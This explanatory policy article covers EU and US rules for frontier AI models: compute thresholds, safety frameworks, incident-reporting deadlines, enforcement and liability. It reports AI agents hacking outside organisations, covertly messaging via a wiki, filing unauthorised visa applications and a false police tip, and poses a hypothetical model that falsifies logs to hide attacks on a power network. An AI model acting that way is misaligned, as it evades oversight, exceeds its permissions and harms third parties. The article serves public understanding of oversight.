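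The Commission allows exceptions to its compute thresholds. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a smaller model counts as general-purpose if it is good at many tasks. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, and developers can contest a classification. The Commission accepts that computation is an imperfect measure of ability, but prefers it because developers can calculate it fairly easily.

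Image generators can count under this definition, but protein models normally fall outside it, because they produce neither language nor pictures.

Both thresholds still appear to apply. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the same figure for the lower threshold. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act adopted in 2026, changed several dates, but the Commission mentions no change to the thresholds in its summary.

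### A company that modifies another's model

Suppose the software company fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens of medical text before selling its chatbot. By the same rule of thumb, the fine-tuning takes 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Under the Commission's guideline, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than one-third as much computation as the original training. Here the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one-third of 6.3 × 10²⁴ and about 2,500 times what the software company used. The company would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Because the company is below the threshold, it has no duties as a model provider, though it is still the provider of the chatbot.

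The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third figure and says that companies will exceed it only in exceptional circumstances. A company that does exceed it has to document only its modification to the model.

The rule spares thousands of small companies a good deal of paperwork, but it measures the size of a change rather than its effect. Fine-tuning far below the one-third threshold can undo a model's refusals. The underlying legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this as a case-by-case assessment, which leaves the Commission some room to act against a small but dangerous modification.

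### From safety framework to model report

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. For those providers, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process that begins well before release.

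The developer first notifies the Commission that it has, or will have, such a model, and writes a safety framework. The framework describes when the developer will run quick tests during training, how it divides each risk into tiers, and what safeguards each tier requires. It also includes an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, which gives regulators some warning.

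The developer has to finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models. After release, it reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if something such as a serious incident suggests that the framework no longer works.

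The next step is to identify the risks. Every signatory has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The developer then looks for other systemic risks, using past incidents and what it knows about similar models, and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm.

The developer evaluates the risks by combining tests of the model with outside information, such as incident records and forecasts. The tests can include attacks on the safeguards and studies of how much the model helps people with a task. The developer estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, in numbers or in words.

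Outside evaluators also help monitor models after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers normally have to give enough of these evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

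The developer next compares its results with the tiers in its framework to decide whether the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels could serve as tiers. At least one tier has to be beyond anything the developer's models have reached. The developer also has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed an ability and users may get past its safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, then assess the risk again.

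The code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring requests and answers, and widening access in stages. The developer can choose among them as long as they reduce the risk enough. The developer must also protect the model's weights from theft until it publishes them or retires the model.

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report explaining what the model can do, how the developer assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer has to update it if the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for instance because people have started using the model in a very different way. The developer has to publish summaries of the framework and the report only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the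 public may learn much less than the regulator.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets fixed deadlines for these reports, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
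| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports cover the cause of the incident, the model's part in it and what the developer has done in response. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this principle to the EU's rules on data breaches, but doubts whether it will always hold in practice.

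The deadlines are useful only if outsiders can find out when they began to run. On 5 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

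### What signing the code changes

Signing the code gives a developer an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the member states endorsed the code on 1 August 2025, and SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the intended benefits as less administrative work and more legal certainty. But the code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the Commission can still fine a signatory, though it will take the company's commitments into account when setting the amount.

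Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Companies can sign individual chapters. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act.

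Meta has the same duties under the Act as companies that signed the code. A company that does not sign has more freedom to choose its methods, but has to do more work to explain to the AI Office how they fulfil those duties. Latham & Watkins expects the office to look for standards comparable to the code's, but notes that holding such a company to the code's exact requirements would contradict the code's voluntary status.

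### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict a model or recall it from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering changes, it normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

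The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers available if these are not enough. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs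 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission did not send requests to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some.

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after more reports of AI agents getting out of control. A spokesman said it was "high time" that developers got "their house in order", and that recalls were possible in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

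*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The formal steps reported so far have all been requests for information.

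The Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over testing. But the Act also requires providers to deal with systemic risks that come from developing a model, as well as from selling it. The exemption makes sense for a prototype that stays in a laboratory, but it is harder to defend for a model that breaks into another organisation's computers, because the victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

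This enforcement creates no new duties for application builders, but a recall could remove the model their product depends on. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but still advises teams to make sure they can switch models.

#### Dates that the AI Omnibus moved

The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
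|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

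A hospital that uses a high-risk system has until December 2027 to meet its duties as a deployer, or until August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The developer of the underlying model already has to comply, unless it released the model before August 2025.

### Too much paperwork or too much freedom?

Like Meta, the law firm Latham & Watkins finds the code burdensome. It expects the safety chapter to require significant administrative work, and warns that the chapter's rules on compliance and audits may conflict with the way companies already divide responsibility. The code also leaves some important questions open, including the criteria for reporting an incident, so a developer could do all the work and still not know whether it had complied.

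Cost alone is a weak objection to the code from companies that can afford to train general-purpose models, and the code allows simpler procedures for smaller firms. Uncertainty is a stronger objection, because a company cannot remove it by hiring more staff.

Other critics think the code gives developers too much freedom. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that current safety frameworks, and the laws based on them, let developers decide which risks are tolerable. International safety standards define tolerable risk by what society will accept, so keeping a model within limits set by its developer does not necessarily show that the public is safe. In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament pointed out in an open letter that the Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked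 the EU to build up the capacity to check those declarations.

The European Union's code of practice specifies when to submit a safety and security framework and how long to keep records, but not how much risk is too much. Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore both follow the code, even if one released its model and the other held back.

Developers face more scrutiny than under NIST's guidance. They must justify their tiers to the AI Office, which can test the model and order changes if it disagrees. The office needs people who can challenge a leading company's biology or cybersecurity tests, and 36 is a small number for that work. The Commission had already faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

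A shared minimum threshold for a few of the worst risks would help with both complaints. For instance, the EU could require specific safeguards for any model that gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Developers would know what regulators expected, and none could gain an advantage by choosing a looser limit. The Commission would have to update the tests often, though, as models become too capable for them.

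## American state laws and the White House accord

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have written their own laws for the companies that train the largest models. These laws require the companies to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and the states can fine companies that don't. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for outside audits, which only Illinois requires by law, but it has no penalties.

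### Three state laws on the same pattern

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York then amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* to match SB 53 more closely. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

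All three laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the rule of thumb that developers use for the EU's thresholds, a model with 1 trillion parameters would exceed 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion training tokens. A very capable model trained with less computation falls outside all three laws.

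Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A hospital that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has no duties under these laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audits |
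| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Same | Same |
| Transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Same | Same |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state (large developers) | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
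| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year (large developers) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The framework has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from its own use of a model. The laws require companies to cover these subjects but let them set their own limits. A company must then follow its framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

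The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Grok's sexualised images hurt many people but would not meet this definition. A ransomware attack in which a criminal closely directed the model would apparently not meet it either, however much damage it did.

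The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company that only just counts as large, whereas the European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3%. The main penalty clauses also cover only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

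Illinois adds the strongest check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with experience in frontier model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit assesses whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

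### An incident discovered on 10 January 2027

Suppose a large developer uses a new frontier model to maintain its own software. At 9 a.m. on Sunday 10 January 2027, an engineer discovers that the model has falsified its activity logs to hide repeated attempts to break into a power company's network. If this is a critical safety incident, the company has these deadlines:

| Who receives the report | Deadline |
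|---|---|
| Police or another suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (all three laws) | 9 a.m. on 11 January |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's attorney general | 9 a.m. on 13 January |
| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 13 January |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 25 January |

The first report can be brief. It gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a description of what happened, and the company can amend it later.

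The deadlines are less certain if the engineer finds only gaps in the logs on 10 January and doesn't prove until 14 January that the model caused them. The company could argue that it discovered the incident on 14 January, which would move California's deadline to 29 January and those of New York and Illinois to 17 January. New York and Illinois could reply that the gaps already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The case would then depend on what the engineer knew on 10 January, so the company should keep a record of it.

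The three laws recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

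The falsified logs could only be the fourth kind of incident, since nobody has been hurt. The company would have to establish that the model meant to deceive it, because a software fault can also corrupt a log. It would also have to decide whether the attempts on the power company show a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack that could have blacked out a city probably would show this, unlike hiding an unfinished coding task, which probably wouldn't. The incident does not count if it happened in a test designed to provoke this kind of deception.

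Surprisingly, none of the three laws would require an incident report if a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody was injured, whereas the EU's code of practice calls for one within five days. By the time the stolen weights contributed to an injury, it would be too late to warn other developers or possible victims.

### California's first year

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says governments face a dilemma because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. California lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to verify what they say.

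Verification is the weaker half. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think the state will have to deal with the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Their report treats several basic questions as still open in November 2026, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports.

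Outsiders cannot yet judge how well incident reporting has worked. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. A low number of reported incidents could mean that models are safe, that the definition of an incident is narrow or that companies are not reporting.

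*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. The state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions to find violations. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, but employees can only report what the company has noticed.

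According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a stronger check, a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and replaced the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. If the 10²⁶ threshold stops matching the most capable models, the department can only recommend that the legislature change it.

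Few people outside the companies have the expertise to check them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the report, but the state is recruiting from the same small group as the companies it has to check.

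### The accord's four layers

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. The text takes up about a page and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering other people's systems.
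2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

In the falsified-logs example, the first layer should have caught the model. If it did not, the internal team or the outside auditor might have discovered that the monitoring relied on logs the model could edit. The board committee would then have had to make sure that someone fixed the monitoring, even if that delayed a product.

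This structure is sensible, and in some ways more demanding than state law. California and New York only require a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and report how far they were involved. None of the three laws requires a board committee. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements, so a signatory that never hired an auditor would break its promise without breaking the law. The published accounts mention no deadline, public report or penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves.

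The signatories disagree with the White House about how much the accord achieves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Its text allows for later laws or regulations. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

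Trump had signed an earlier executive order on AI on 2 June. The journalist Jeremy Kahn, in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026), describes everything the administration did before October as voluntary in form, with a strong hint that it would limit releases by companies that refused. His account omits the export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline ten days after the June executive order. This use of export controls showed that the administration could compel a company when it wanted to, but it had no settled rules that other companies could follow.

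State law could make parts of the accord enforceable. If a signatory writes the four layers into its published framework, California can fine it for not following them. A company that falsely claimed to have done the audits could also violate the ban on misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk. A company can avoid this by leaving the accord out of its framework.

The Justice Department also gave the accord a little weight on 3 December, when it cited the accord's call for rigorous internal controls in guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' use of AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the guidance creates no new legal obligations. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious compliance programme even if the programme failed to prevent a crime, and early detection and self-reporting count in the company's favour.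 Instructing an AI system to follow the law is not enough. A company under investigation would therefore benefit from having built the four layers.

### The federal demand for incident reports

Ten days after the accord, the government went further. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody processed them. According to Kahn, the model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police system flagged as spam. Anthropic seems to have found these incidents only when it reviewed its logs.

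*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the government's response on 9 October. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had just created, told all AI companies to disclose such incidents and repair the damage. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) also reported the demand. The task force called it a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

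The demand is not yet a rule in the way the state laws are. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach. A company that discovered falsified logs on 10 January would therefore know its state deadlines to the hour, but might still be waiting for the federal procedure.

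The federal demand covers incidents that the state laws miss. The visa applications caused no deaths or injuries, and Anthropic described the model as a "non-frontier research agent", so the incident would probably not have been reportable under any of the three laws. It was still worth reporting, because a model that fills in government forms without permission may do something worse later.

Both approaches share a weakness, since companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Anthropic's model had submitted its first application about five months before the State Department heard of it. A rule requiring companies to review their agents' logs regularly would address this weakness better than a shorter reporting deadline.

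### Liability for harm

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. If a model contributed to $1 billion in damage, a $1 million fine would cover only a thousandth of it. A developer that expected to pay the full amount would have good reason to look for dangers that regulators had not thought of.

New York and Illinois did not give victims a new right to sue under their acts. But all three laws leave duties under other laws in place, and those duties can cover harm far below the threshold for a catastrophe. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Such a claim depends on showing what the company should have foreseen and done. That is hard when only the company fully understands its systems, but published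 frameworks and incident reports could help by recording what it knew.

Strict liability would remove that difficulty, because a company would have to pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn compares it to laws in many places that make a tiger's owner responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Supporters would apply the same principle to frontier AI because the developer chooses to create the danger and profits from it.

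The comparison works best for a hosted model, which the developer can monitor, restrict and switch off. It works badly for open weights because the developer can't control downloaded copies. A developer facing unlimited claims over altered copies might stop publishing weights, and researchers and small companies that depend on free models would then lose them because of other people's crimes. Kahn lists reduced open-source development among the drawbacks.

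A legislature could limit an open developer's liability to harm that was foreseeable without significant changes to the model, much as the EU's ban on sexual deepfake generators does. But the EU's text leaves open whether fine-tuning away a model's refusals counts as a significant change, and courts would have to settle the same question under an American law. Open developers would be protected from the most likely claims if it counts, but most of the original problem would return if it doesn't.

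A start-up with $5 million cannot pay a $100 million judgment, so the threat of one gives it little more reason to be careful than the threat of a $5 million judgment. Compulsory insurance would help victims and reward safer companies with lower premiums, but insurers have few past cases to base prices on. Large developers could absorb the cost more easily.

Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for mistakes in a hospital's chatbot may prefer to sell its own medical chatbot, which it can control. Liability would work better if each party were liable for what it controls, with the developer answering for the model's failures to refuse requests and the hospital for a badly designed records system. New York's act allows for this, because a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the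 harm.

### Whether federal law should replace the state laws

Companies that operate nationwide have to comply with all three states' laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will offer them there. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, accused Congress and the president of failing to pass similar rules because many of them are captive to special interests, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

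A single federal law would have advantages. The falsified logs would require three state reports with two different deadlines, and other states could add more. National security is also a federal responsibility, and a state emergency office is poorly placed to respond to a foreign government's theft of a model. But if Congress replaced the state laws with only something like the accord, promises would replace companies' binding duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation also worries that a federal copy of SB 53 would make a weak law the national standard. It quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

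The accord cannot replace the state laws by itself because it is an agreement, not an act of Congress. California's SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it, and all three states have also prepared for a federal reporting system. California and New York may let a developer meet their incident rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent, though New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

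Michael's reporting system could therefore spare companies some duplication without Congress overriding any state laws. It would need written standards as strict as the states' own, which the October demand does not yet include. Even then, Illinois would keep its audits until the federal government required something similar.
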